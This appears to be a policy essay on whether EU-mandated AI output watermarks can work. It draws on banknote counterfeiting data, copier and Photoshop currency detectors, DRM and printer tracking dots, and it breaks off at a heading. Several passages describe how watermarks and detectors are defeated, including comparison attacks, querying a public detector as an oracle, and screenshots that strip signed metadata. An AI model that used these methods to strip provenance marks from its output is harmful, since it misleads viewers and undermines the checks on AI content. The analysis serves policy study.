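# What banknote security, medicine serialization and DRM predict about mandated AI watermarks

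## What protective marks are for and how they fail

A protective mark is a sign on an object or file that lets people or machines tell where it came from. Central banks print marks on money, drug makers put them on medicine packs, and music and film companies have hidden them in recordings. The newest use is in generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video on request. Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers of these systems to mark their output so that machines can recognise it. Some providers will not comply, and some AI models run on private computers beyond any provider's control. Older marking systems had similar gaps, and they have run long enough for us to see whether a required mark can work when some producers do not apply it.

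### Watermarks, signed metadata and detectors

A digital watermark is a pattern in the content itself, made by slightly changing pixels or sound, or by statistically favoring certain words. People do not notice it, but detection software can find it, ideally even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. Signed metadata is a note attached to the file that records what made it and who edited it. A cryptographic signature covers both the note and the content, so any later change to either invalidates it. The main standard for such notes, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

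Signed metadata gives a definite answer but is easily lost. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that a screenshot is enough to remove it. A watermark can survive a screenshot, but detecting it is probabilistic. Some companies therefore use both, and the watermark can carry an identifier that lets a checker find the lost metadata in a database.

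A detector is a device, program or service that reports whether a mark is present. Each AI developer's detector usually finds only that developer's watermark, so a person who gets no hit may have used the wrong detector, as Srinivasan (2024) warned in *Detecting AI fingerprints*. That problem has eased a little because OpenAI has announced that it will adopt SynthID, Google's watermark, alongside Content Credentials.

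Open-weight models are harder to deal with. Their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the model produces), so anyone can download, run and change them. Srinivasan noted that if a separate step in the accompanying code adds the watermark, a user can switch it off by deleting a few lines.

### Who wants the mark to be there

A certifying mark, such as a security feature on a banknote, shows that an item is genuine. The note's holder wants the mark there because the note buys nothing without it, so a cheat has to forge it. A flagging mark, such as a watermark on an AI picture, shows that an item is artificial or restricted. Someone passing the picture off as a photograph wants the mark gone, and must either remove it or find a tool that never applied it.

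A mark that certifies a document needs a different design from one that flags AI content. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) contrasts digital signatures, which should break when someone alters the document, with AI watermarks, which should still be readable after considerable alteration.

Removal means making marked content pass as unmarked. The simplest case is taking a screenshot of an AI picture to drop its signed metadata. Forgery means putting a mark on something that should not carry it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who strips the marks from an AI picture, adds a claim that a camera took it, and signs the picture with a stolen certificate.

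Forgery also works against marks that flag AI content, because an attacker can use them to make a real picture seem fake. In another of their scenarios, the attacker makes a trivial edit to a genuine photograph with an AI tool. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image, and a crude checker then presents the whole photograph as AI-made. The attack doesn't require breaking any cryptography. A politician who wants to discredit a damaging photograph might find it more useful than removing a mark.

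Certifying and flagging marks also differ in who has a reason to look. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, modelled the person who takes a banknote in payment. That person loses money if three things happen together: the note is fake, they miss it, and the next person catches it. The expected loss is therefore roughly

chance the note is fake × chance of missing it × chance the next person catches it × face value.

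Quercioli and Smith put counterfeits at about one in 10,000 US notes. Someone handed a fake loses money if they miss it and then can't spend it. If each of those chances is one half (an assumption for illustration), the expected loss on a $100 note is a quarter of a cent. That justifies little more than a glance, but the person who checks the note is the one who would bear the loss. The incentive to check grows with the value of the note. It also grows when other people check more carefully, because a missed fake is then harder to spend.

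Someone who forwards an AI-generated picture loses nothing when the next viewer finds the watermark, so checking is left to those with their own reasons to do it, such as newspapers, teachers or the platforms that carry the content. Susser and colleagues expect a company that runs both the generator and the platform to want the information a watermark provides, but they see little motive for a provider to produce evidence that its tool was involved when the output goes elsewhere.

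### What a missing mark means

A banknote without its security features is counterfeit or defective, but a picture without an AI mark may be a photograph, an AI picture whose mark someone removed, or the output of a model that never added marks.

When a platform flags marked pictures, the pictures left unflagged are less likely to be synthetic. Suppose half the pictures in a feed are synthetic and four in five of those carry a mark that the platform can read. Out of 100 pictures, the platform flags 40. Of the remaining 60, 10 are synthetic, so the chance that an unflagged picture is synthetic is one in six, down from one in two. That would be a real gain if those 10 were a random sample of the synthetic pictures, but they probably are not. People who mean to deceive have the most reason to remove the mark or pick a tool without one, so deceptive pictures should collect among the unflagged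 ones.

Viewers seem to treat the absence of an AI label as a sign that content is authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed people in Germany Instagram-style posts, some with AI labels. Seeing labelled images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic, an effect about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with 11,044 respondents, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Both studies tested visible labels rather than hidden marks, so the effect should arise only where a platform turns the mark into something people see. There, partial marking makes the fakes it misses slightly more credible.

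An alternative is to certify genuine content and treat anything without a certificate with suspicion. Several manufacturers already sell cameras that sign their pictures. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design" in its *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), and hopes that missing metadata will one day be a sufficient warning.

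For that to happen, nearly all honest content would have to carry credentials, but C2PA (2025) presents its specifications as a basis for "global, opt-in, adoption". Platforms would also have to stop discarding credentials. LinkedIn shows a Content Credentials icon on signed images, but IPTC found that the displayed images no longer contain the credential metadata.

Even a successful marking scheme would do harm if people came to distrust genuine content that lacks a mark. The World Privacy Forum points out that missing C2PA metadata can itself count against content. Young and colleagues raise the case of citizens who film atrocities without access to signing tools, and whose footage would look suspect as a result.

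Detectors can also report a mark in content that has none. This is a false positive, and it happens, for instance, when a university's software attributes a student's own essay to an AI model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checks 20,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 200 students. Srinivasan thought even that rate was probably too high for education. Watermark detectors have an advantage over software that guesses from style. The provider planted the pattern, so statisticians can often calculate how rarely it would appear by chance. A stricter threshold reduces false accusations but misses more marked text.

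### Where a rule can act

A marking law can place its duty on the producer, the distributor, whatever reads the mark, or the person who evades it.

The European Union places the duty to mark AI output on the producer, meaning the provider of the AI system. Starting there makes sense because only the producer can mark an item when it is made. However, non-participants, meaning providers, devices or programs that do not apply the mark or do not check for it, also do the most damage at this stage. Regulators may be unable to reach a provider abroad or detect a hobbyist running an altered open-weight model.

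A distributor is often easier to find than a producer. Websites that host AI models for download and social networks that carry pictures are distributors in the same sense as wholesalers and shops. California's AI Transparency Act, one of the laws that Young and colleagues list, will bar hosting platforms from knowingly offering generative systems that do not mark their output. Such a rule can affect a foreign producer who needs a local distributor, but not files that people share directly.

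Rules on the reader require a device or platform to look for the mark and respond. Boing Boing (2006) reported on a US bill that would have required every manufacturer of recording equipment to include a detector for a watermark named VEIL, so that the recorder could shut off when it detected a protected programme. The bill targeted the analogue hole, which is the loss of protection when someone plays, shows or prints content and records it again, for instance by pointing a camcorder at a television. Boing Boing objected that a parent could not film a child's first steps in a room where the television was on. A detector cannot distinguish such a recording from piracy. The rule also works only if almost every recorder complies, because one that ignores the mark can make a clean copy for everyone else.

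Laws also penalize evaders. US law makes it a crime to knowingly pass a counterfeit note, and China's rules on synthetic media forbid people to delete, alter or conceal the required labels. Enforcing such penalties depends on identifying the offender. A forged banknote remains as evidence of the crime, but a file looks like any other once someone has successfully removed its flagging mark.

The reader probably matters most to a flagging mark after the producer, because the mark has no effect unless someone checks it. Shopkeepers check banknotes because they bear the loss if they accept a counterfeit, but few people have a personal reason to look for an AI watermark.

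### How watermarks fail

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, classified the ways to defeat watermarks in *How Watermarks Fail* (2006), a post on the blog Freedom to Tinker. He had earlier led a successful attack on the music industry's most ambitious watermarking scheme. The post focuses on removing watermarks, and most of the methods it lists start with finding where the mark is.

The most powerful attack on a watermark compares a marked file with the same file without the mark. Felten likened this to the Rosetta Stone, on which a known language helped scholars read an unknown one. The differences between the two files show where the mark is, which is usually enough to remove it from other files too. This is harder when an AI watermark is added during generation, because an unmarked copy may never exist. A system that marks finished pictures does start from an unmarked copy, but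 normally only the provider has it.

An attacker without a clean copy can find watermark information by comparing several copies that carry different marks and seeing where they differ. Theorists have designed marks that should survive comparison of a limited number of copies, but Felten judged that the assumptions behind these designs rarely hold in practice.

Access to a detector gives an attacker two more routes. The attacker can take the device or program apart to learn where it checks for the mark. If that is too hard, the attacker can query the detector instead, making small changes to a marked picture and resubmitting it until the detector reports no mark. Security researchers call a detector used this way an oracle, and the method a detector access attack. The attacker doesn't need to understand how the watermark works, but must be able to query the detector many times.

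From these attacks Felten derived a ranking of designs, from strongest to weakest:

1. Each file exists in a single marked version, the mark's location is secret, and no device in public hands can detect it. A record company that searches broadcasts and downloads for its own hidden mark is in this position.
2. Each file has a single mark, but consumer devices check for it. Attackers can dissect those devices or query them.
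3. Each customer receives a differently marked copy, which invites comparison.
4. Each customer receives a differently marked copy and everyone knows how to read the marks. Attackers can compare copies without having to dissect anything.

Digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits how people can copy or use media and software, could use watermarks in two ways, and both fell into the weak classes. Either every player had to check for the mark, which gave attackers access to detectors, or every customer needed a separate mark. Felten concluded that watermarking was useful for some purposes but poorly suited to DRM.

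AI watermarks fall into different classes, and the choice between them is partly political. A provider that keeps its detector private comes close to the strongest design, although Srinivasan cautioned that the marked output itself can leak information about the watermark. Google lets anyone query a SynthID detector, and California's law requires providers to offer the public a detection tool. Public detectors let ordinary people check what they see, but they expose the mark to the attacks on Felten's second class. Young and colleagues want safeguards such as multiple watermarks or unique keys in place before a company opens its detector. Srinivasan suggested charging for each query, which would make long runs of trial and error expensive. A watermark that identifies the individual user, which Susser and colleagues consider feasible for video, would be closer to the third class and would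 create a surveillance problem.

Felten's ranking assumes that somebody has marked the file. A record company has every reason to mark its own property thoroughly. An AI provider marks material that its customers will use, for the benefit of strangers who will see it later, and a customer who dislikes the mark can switch to a provider that doesn't add one instead of trying to remove it. Srinivasan therefore thought a realistic aim was to raise the barrier, so that most AI content from popular commercial systems carries a mark. Srinivasan expected this to help little during an election or a disaster, when a malicious actor could choose an unmarked model.

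Susser and colleagues accept most of this but propose a different use for watermarks. A platform could count them to estimate how much synthetic material it carries, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. Weak marks and some removal would matter less for such a count, and a few large providers could cover a substantial share of all output. The count would still miss material from anyone who does not watermark, and it would not help a viewer who needs to know whether a particular picture is synthetic.

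## Banknote security features

Banknotes carry certifying marks on a very large scale, and central banks count the forgeries, so we can see how long a good mark resists forgery. Banknotes are also close to the best case for any marking scheme, because one institution makes every genuine note, everyone who takes one in payment wants it to be real, and the police take forgery seriously. If marks work poorly under these conditions, they should work even worse on AI content.

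### Marks for the public, for machines and for the central bank

People can check some of a note's security features without equipment. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007), a Bank of Canada account of one series of notes, describes a typical set. A metallic stripe changes colour when someone tilts the note. Against the light, a ghostly portrait and a solid thread appear, and irregular marks on the two sides join to form a number. Engraved plates leave raised ink that a finger can feel. A colour copier captures how a note looks from one angle in one light, but these features depend on tilting the note, lighting it from behind or touching it.

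Cash machines, vending machines and the counters in bank branches typically measure other properties, such as the magnetism of the ink or the way the note reflects infrared light. A forger working by eye may not know that these matter. Central banks also keep some features secret, and their own sorting machines look for them when commercial banks send notes back. (Some notes also carry patterns that make copiers refuse to reproduce them.)

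These layers back each other up. A fake stripe that passes in a dim bar may not get the note past a deposit machine, and the central bank can still catch a note that the machine accepts. By then the shopkeeper has already handed over the goods, but catching the fake takes it out of circulation and lets the central bank count what the public missed. The forger also can't test a fake against the secret features. Felten ranked watermarks with no public detector highest for much the same reason.

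The "superdollar" shows how closely a well-funded forger can copy a banknote. These forgeries of the US $100 note turned up in several countries from the late 1980s. They were printed with engraved plates on cotton-and-linen paper, like the real note. US officials accused North Korea of making them. Ordinary cash handlers could easily miss them, but specialists could identify them by small differences in the printing. The United States has since redesigned the note twice.

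Few organisations can produce superdollars, the high-quality counterfeit US banknotes, and each note still needs paper, ink and somebody to spend it. But one skilled person can write software that removes an AI watermark, and everyone else can download it.

### Canada's counterfeiting surge

The Bank of Canada has issued a new design roughly every 15 years since 1935, because forgers get better at copying a familiar one. Its 1954 series circulated for 13 years before heavy counterfeiting began. By 1973 there were more than 950 fakes for every million genuine $50 notes, and retailers were wary of the $50 for years afterwards.

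The Bank of Canada responded to the colour photocopier with a foil patch that shifted from gold to green, first used on a note in 1989 after 16 years of development. According to Moxley and colleagues, it protected the higher denominations for most of the 1990s. Then a forger in Ontario began producing $100 notes with good paper, fluorescent elements and an imitation of the patch. The Bank's *Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025), a template affidavit for use in court, puts the peak at about four of these fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes. That was enough for about 15% of retailers between Windsor and Montréal to put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, including genuine ones.

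The next design made counterfeiting worse. The Bank had planned to print it on a new material, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier pulled out in December 1999. The Bank issued the $10 note on cotton paper instead in January 2001, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the mark the plastic would have carried. By then anyone with a home computer and an inkjet printer could make a passable copy of a note's artwork. In 2004 there were 1,292 fake $10 notes per million genuine ones, and 601 fake $20 notes per million.

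In 2004 the counterfeiting rate across all denominations was 470 per million, according to *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), an assessment by the RCMP, Canada's national police. The RCMP gives over 648,000 fakes passed that year, while the Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* gives 552,700, which fits the rate of 470 better. Both figures are more than 25 times the 21,200 that the Bank reports for 1992.

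From 2002 the Bank of Canada designed stronger notes, trained retailers, lobbied police and prosecutors to take counterfeiting more seriously, and pulled older notes out of circulation. New $20, $50 and $100 notes with a metallic stripe appeared in 2004, and upgraded $10 and $5 notes followed in 2005 and 2006. The Bank began issuing plastic (polymer) notes in 2011. Its *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020) gives a figure for 2010, the year before the polymer notes, and the Bank puts the rate for 2024 well below its target of 30.

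| Period | Counterfeits per million genuine notes |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 470 |
| 2005 | 326 |
| 2006 | 221 |
| July 2007 | 133 |
| 2010 | 35 |
| 2014 | 36 |
| 2024 | 9 |

### Which of the measures worked

The Bank's 2006 report gave most of the credit to the new notes and to police success in breaking up counterfeiting operations, and some to tougher courts and better checking by retailers. The RCMP added that criminals had found something more profitable. By 2007 credit and debit card fraud was costing Canada almost $400 million a year, about a hundred times the value of the counterfeit money.

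Nobody ran a controlled comparison, but forgers' choice of notes provides some evidence. Moxley and colleagues report that nearly three-quarters of the fakes detected between 2004 and 2006 were of older series. Yet by the end of 2006 the new series made up about 87% of the notes in active circulation, excluding the newly upgraded $5. Card fraud might explain why there were fewer forgers, but not why the remaining ones preferred the old designs. Novelty doesn't explain that preference either, since the $10 note of 2001 was new and forgers copied it heavily. The RCMP found that people working at home had largely given up on the striped notes, while organised groups had learned to copy them.

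The effect of policing is harder to assess. The RCMP set up its dedicated counterfeit teams in 2006, by which time the rate had already fallen by about half, so they cannot have started the decline. Ordinary investigations probably helped, because a few groups made a large share of the fakes. One case in British Columbia accounted for about a fifth of the value of all counterfeits passed or seized in 2004. In Winnipeg, the supply dried up after police arrested one group's ringleader in 2005.

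The effect of retailer training is the least certain. The national campaign began in 2004, alongside the new notes, and the Bank's published figures do not separate their effects. It may be impossible to separate them, because a security feature does not stop counterfeits in a shop where nobody knows to check it.

The counterfeiting rate had already fallen from 470 to 35 before the first polymer note appeared, so polymer gets too much credit for the overall decline. Coin World's *Canada's use of polymer for notes thwarts forgers* (2016) relays a news report that credits the polymer notes with a 74% drop in fakes in 2015, and they may well have caused much of that drop.

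Canadian banknotes provide the cleanest evidence that design matters. When polymer notes had reached 75% of circulation, forgers were copying them at a rate of only 0.56 per million, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate 'extremely low' for Canadian polymer notes*. The Bank of Canada counted about 10,800 fakes of older designs in 2016 and 6,500 of polymer notes. If polymer notes still made up at least three-quarters of circulation, forgers were copying the older designs at least about five times as often, note for note. Forgers of both kinds faced the same police, courts and temptation to switch to card fraud. Cashiers' unfamiliarity with the old notes may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

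The advantage did not last, and by 2019 the number of polymer fakes had risen to about 28,000, or at least 13 per million. The RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* shows that the number of fakes passed rose again, from 22,478 in 2024 to 42,204 in 2025. Police seizures more than tripled over the same period, to 154,622. If the stock of genuine notes barely changed, the 2025 rate was about 17 per million, still a tiny fraction of the 2004 rate.

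The people making the fakes seem to have changed too. In 2014 almost all the counterfeits that police examined came from inkjet printers and copiers, and only 201 came from offset presses, which commercial printers use. In 2025 offset presses produced over 121,000 of the counterfeits examined, about 62%.

Some recent counterfeits are good. In *Police warn of increase counterfeit bills circulating in community* (2026), the North Vancouver RCMP described plastic notes with holographic stickers, all with the same serial number. Similar notes appeared in Nanaimo, where the RCMP (2026) said that the stripe peels off. A Quebec retail association said that even a trained eye could hardly detect the fakes it was seeing, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Significant increase in the circulation of counterfeit bills in retail stores* (2025). The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2025* announced that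 a new $20 note with stronger security features will be issued in early 2027, with a $5 note to follow. The new $20 would arrive about 16 years after the first polymer notes, close to the Bank's traditional interval.

### Rates in the euro area and the United States

The European Central Bank (ECB) withdrew about 444,000 counterfeits in 2025, 20% fewer than the year before. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 14 per million genuine notes, one of the lowest since the currency began. About 80% of the counterfeits were €20 and €50 notes. The euro is still due for new designs, and the ECB (2026) reported in September that almost ten million people took part in a survey about them.

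The Federal Reserve's estimate, the best available for the United States, is that about $15 million in counterfeits is circulating at any one time (Mitchell, *Fall in US Counterfeits, Says New Report*). That is roughly one note in 80,000, far below the one in 10,000 that Quercioli and Smith used. The Secret Service recorded $102 million in counterfeits passed during 2023. If the two figures cover roughly the same notes, a typical fake circulates for about two months before someone catches it.

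The US figure of one in 80,000, or about 12 per million, isn't directly comparable to the euro's 14 per million. The ECB counts the fakes it finds over a year, while the US figure estimates how many are in circulation at once.

Rates per million may also understate how common counterfeits are among the notes people spend. Reid, in *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, cites central bank reports that only about 20% of notes are used for payments. The rest are mostly held as savings. If nearly all counterfeits are among the notes used for payments, the rate there could be five times the published one, or about 70 per million for the euro.

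### Withdrawing a design

A central bank can retire a weak design because notes regularly return to it. Shops deposit their takings at commercial banks, which send worn and surplus notes to the central bank, and the central bank replaces old notes with ones of the new design. Eventually the authorities can end the old design's status as legal tender, and shops stop accepting it.

An old design remains useful to forgers until that process is complete, and sometimes after. In 2002 and 2003, Canada had a burst of counterfeits of a series that had long since dropped out of circulation. Jamaica's old cotton notes stopped being legal tender on July 1, 2025, but the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that copies of them still made up most of the counterfeits found that year. By the end of the year, polymer notes made up 96.8% of the currency by value.

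Britain replaced its round pound coin quickly. The Royal Mint introduced a twelve-sided coin in March 2017, when about one in 30 round pounds was fake. The new coin has two metals, an image that changes with the viewing angle and a hidden feature that machines can detect. The round coin lost its legal tender status that October, which gave people a good reason to take their old coins to a bank.

Nothing similar is possible for published content. A provider whose watermark has failed can use a better one on everything its model generates from then on, but copies of the older pictures are on servers and phones it does not control, and nobody gains by submitting them for a new mark. The provider also has to decide whether its detector should still accept the old watermark. If it does, forgers can keep adding that watermark to genuine photographs. If it doesn't, every AI picture that carries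 only the old watermark will pass as unmarked.

### Incentives, and whether the marks matter at all

Only the Bank of Canada can lawfully issue Canadian notes, so any note it did not print is counterfeit. A sole issuer can also force everyone else to adapt. The Bank spent close to $20 million developing its first polymer series, and it estimated in its affidavit that businesses spent another $100 million adjusting their machines to accept the notes. Businesses had little choice if they wanted to keep taking cash, but AI providers and platforms are under no such commercial pressure to read each other's watermarks.

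Central banks don't refund people left holding counterfeit notes, because they think refunds would encourage more counterfeiting. In an affidavit meant to persuade judges that passing fakes is a serious crime, the Bank of Canada calculates that a food shop with a 5% profit margin has to sell $2,000 worth of goods to make up for one fake $100 note.

Perhaps these incentives and the police are the main reason counterfeiting is rare, and the marks contribute little. Some evidence supports this. The ECB says that most counterfeit euros have no security features or very poor imitations. Some counterfeits found in Germany had "MovieMoney" or "Prop copy" printed on them, according to the Bundesbank's *Loss arising from counterfeits falls significantly*. Somebody accepted those notes, so the public can't be checking very carefully, yet the counterfeiting rate is still low.

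A crude fake that gets past one careless cashier is likely to fail with the next person or at the bank's counting machine, so the forger needs a new victim for almost every note. In 2007, the RCMP thought counterfeiters were limited by their ability to distribute notes rather than to print them. Security marks help limit distribution even when most people never look at them, because they make it hard for a fake to keep circulating.

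The incentives also cannot explain why counterfeiting rates changed over time. Canada had a sole issuer, no refunds and criminal penalties in 2004, when its counterfeiting rate was about fifty times that of 2024. Britain's round pound had the same incentives, and its rate of one in 30 was about seventy times Canada's rate in its worst year. The pound was a special case, though, because hardly anyone inspects a coin worth so little.

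Policing and incentives probably do a lot to keep counterfeiting rare, but the quality of the marks strongly affects which money forgers copy and who can copy it. The marks on notes kept amateurs out for about a decade at a time but worked less well against organised groups. An AI watermark may not stop amateurs for even that long, because they can use removal tools made by professionals.

Based on the experience with banknotes, we therefore expect AI watermarks to stop casual users until removal tools become easy to get, and to need regular replacement. We also expect them to achieve less than banknote security features, because people who pass on unmarked content lose nothing by doing so.

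## Copiers, printers and image software that detect money or mark pages

By the early 1990s, colour copiers were good enough that central banks had to worry about counterfeiting in offices and homes as well as in criminal print shops. Redesigning a banknote takes years, so they also asked equipment makers to help. Many copiers, scanner programs and image editors now won't process an image if they detect signs of a banknote. Many colour laser printers mark every page with a hidden code that identifies the machine. Most owners of these tools don't want to forge money, just as most users of AI image generators don't want to deceive anyone.

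### The five circles

*The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page note by a Cambridge computer scientist, explains how colour copiers recognise money. They search for five circles, each a millimetre across, in a fixed arrangement. The circles are usually yellow, so people hardly notice them in the artwork, but they show up clearly in the blue channel of a scan. The copier finds circles of the right size, then checks whether they form the pattern. Kuhn named the pattern after the euro and the constellation Orion.

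The circles are a flagging mark on a banknote whose other security marks are certifying ones. Nobody who takes a note in payment checks for the circles, so a forger who blurs them out doesn't make the note harder to spend. They are also very easy to forge. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers* reported that five circles on an otherwise blank sheet made one copier respond as if it had found currency. Anyone could make an ordinary document harder to copy by printing the circles on it.

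### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

Home scanners and image editors let people copy banknotes without a copier. In May 2000 the governors of the G10 central banks authorised work on a deterrence system for personal computers, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). This produced the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS), software that recognises protected banknotes and blocks the user from capturing or reproducing them. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, then made up of 27 central banks and note printers, ran the project, and Digimarc, a US watermarking company, wrote the code. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) lists Adobe Photoshop, Jasc Paint Shop Pro, HP printer drivers and Canon scanner software among the products that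 included it.

The public learned about Photoshop's banknote detection in January 2004, after a customer complained in an Adobe forum that the program behaved oddly with a picture of a $20 note. Adobe had left the feature out of its instructions at the bankers' request, according to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster, 2004) is an email chain that a Federal Reserve official forwarded to colleagues. In it, an Adobe manager tells the Bank of Canada that the outcry has taken "a little longer than I expected" and then asks the Bank to approve Adobe's public reply.

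Steven Murdoch, another Cambridge researcher, tested the detector by automatically generating altered pictures and checking which ones the software still blocked. This is essentially a detector access attack with Photoshop as the oracle. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) reports that the detector did not rely on the five circles. Photoshop opened a piece of a £10 note that contained all the known circles, but blocked the piece when it was one column of pixels wider, even after Murdoch blanked out the circles.

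The detector recognised a square from a £20 note that covered about 1.5% of the scanned image. JPEG compression hid a piece of the note only at a very low quality setting. But stretching the piece by 10%, rotating it by about 11 degrees or shrinking it to 80% of its size was enough to hide it from the detector.

Network World's *No can scan* called Photoshop's banknote check "hardly effective", because a user could apparently copy the note in another graphics program and paste it into Photoshop. Murdoch thought it would also be fairly easy to alter the program to skip the check. By December 2004, Murdoch and Laurie had reverse-engineered enough of the code to describe several of its processing steps. Felten's second class of watermark, in which consumer devices do the checking, has this weakness.

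### Why manufacturers joined

No general law required companies to include the CDS. In a draft reply, Adobe said that the last person to hold a counterfeit note bears the loss, and that this person could be an Adobe customer. It also said it had tried to "largely satisfy government requests without impacting normal usage".

The second explanation seems more important. The code was free, Adobe said it slowed Photoshop by a fraction of a second, and hardly any customers edit pictures of money. Adobe would have gained very little by refusing, and it would have looked bad if forgers had then turned out to be using Photoshop.

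Companies also had reason to think that a law might follow if they refused. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes adoption as voluntary, but adds that some countries are considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions. Copier makers had faced a similar choice a decade earlier, when they feared that governments would restrict their whole industry if its machines became known as forgers' tools.

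Because the arrangement was voluntary, Adobe could bargain over the detector's quality. Murdoch cites an Adobe statement that it had rejected earlier versions because they blocked too many innocent images. The version it accepted erred toward missing banknotes instead, and Murdoch could not produce a false positive. A company that can decline a detector will probably insist on one that rarely annoys its customers, even if that lets more forgers through.

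Photoshop still blocked some legitimate users. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) quotes Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer who could not use it to reproduce Bank of England notes even though he had the bank's written permission. The software had no way to check whether a user had permission. Adobe told such users to ask the relevant central bank for approved images that Photoshop would open.

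This voluntary cooperation is only weak evidence that AI providers would do the same. The CDS affects only the rare customer who opens a picture of a banknote, whereas an AI watermark affects every picture a customer makes, including those they want to pass off as their own work.

### Closed code and open-source editors

The central banks kept the detection method secret because they expected counterfeiters to try to defeat it. Even the companies that built it into their products did not receive the source code. Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, asked how closely Adobe had been able to study the software it was installing on customers' computers.

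Secrecy also kept the detector out of much open-source software. The image editor GIMP, for example, uses the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who distributes a program under it to make the source code available. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that developers therefore could not build a closed detector into GPL software. If the central banks had published the code, a counterfeiter could have deleted the check and rebuilt the program.

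Murdoch and Laurie added that this might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting. The security writer Bruce Schneier praised the system because it "stops the casual counterfeiter". That is plausible for someone who tries to copy a note on impulse with whatever is on the computer, but less so for someone willing to spend ten minutes looking for another program.

### The European proposal to make detection compulsory

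The European Central Bank wanted a legal requirement. In a December 2000 opinion, it repeated a concern it had first raised in 1998 and noted that compulsory devices in colour copiers were "still under consideration" (European Central Bank, 2001). A consultation that closed in December 2003 went further, proposing to include deterrence technology in all equipment and software sold in the EU that could capture, transfer or manipulate digital images for counterfeiting.

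Murdoch and Laurie asked which programs such a rule would cover. The image editor GIMP was an obvious candidate, but a programming language such as Perl can also manipulate images, and so can programs that run on the Linux kernel, the core of an open-source operating system. Applied literally, the rule would have made it illegal to distribute much free software. If free software had been exempt, forgers could have used it instead.

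By May 2004, OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, had put the law "on ice" while central banks negotiated voluntary agreements, European Voice (2004) reported. An ECB expert told the newspaper that legislation remained an option if the talks failed. In *Euro banknotes* (2004), published that August, the ECB still wanted a mandate covering manufacturers and importers of PC hardware and software.

No such law seems to have followed. The European Central Bank (2013) did set a much narrower rule, under which electronic reproductions of euro notes are lawful only if the producer takes adequate technical measures to deter print-outs. The rule places no duty on the makers of scanners and software.

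The voluntary system has lasted. Digimarc's contract with the central banks runs to the end of 2029 (Digimarc, 2022), and the group has grown to 36 members. The threat of a law may have been enough to bring in the large companies, but it did nothing about the programs that could not take part.

### Did home counterfeiting fall?

The CDS was introduced when home counterfeiting was at its worst in Canada. Richard Wall, the Bank of Canada's representative on the central bank group, told reporters in January 2004 that nearly all counterfeit currency in the country came from personal computers and inkjet printers. Canada's counterfeiting rate then fell by more than 90% in ten years, so homemade counterfeiting must have fallen a great deal.

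The CDS probably explains little of the fall in Canadian counterfeiting, although the timing fits. Canada introduced better notes and stronger policing in the same years, and there is more evidence for the effect of both. A decade after the CDS became public, almost all the fakes that Canadian police examined were still made with the kind of equipment that the central banks had tried to stop forgers from using.

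The euro figures are also hard to interpret. The European Central Bank (ECB) recovered about 618,000 counterfeits in the year to June 2004, when around 9 billion notes were in circulation. That is roughly 69 per million notes, about five times the rate in 2025, but a new series of notes accounts for an unknown part of the fall. The ECB (2025) still lists digital imaging hardware and software among the tools that counterfeiters use.

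Measuring the effect properly would require knowing how many people tried to copy a note, saw the warning and gave up, and nobody seems to have collected that number. The system may well have deterred many teenagers, but it would be nearly impossible to tell.

### Yellow dots

Under the second measure, the printer adds a pattern of tiny yellow dots to each colour page so that investigators can later work out which machine produced it. The dots are too faint to see in ordinary light, and they do not stop anyone from printing.

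*Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based mostly on government documents, traces the scheme to talks between European central banks and the copier industry. The industry was then almost entirely Japanese, so the central banks could negotiate with one trade association. Its members proposed a "voluntary arrangement", which seems to have begun in 1993. (Slides from a 2007 talk, *Decoding Identifying Printer Information*, suggest that the US Secret Service may have made private deals as early as the 1980s.)

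An investigator scanned a suspect note into a program called BITMAP, which identified the manufacturer of the machine. The investigator then asked that manufacturer's designated contact to identify the copier. By 1998 the association was sending the software to about 23 countries on floppy disks. In 1997 the central banks were collecting complaints about manufacturers that were slow to answer.

Customers knew nothing about this for years. In October 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, announced that it had broken the code in the dots printed by one product line, the Xerox DocuColor. Xerox had earlier indicated that only the Secret Service could read the dots, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. A small team of EFF researchers and volunteers compared test pages sent in by supporters to see which parts of the pattern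 changed from page to page. EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide* describes a grid of 15 by 8 positions that records the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

### The Dresden study

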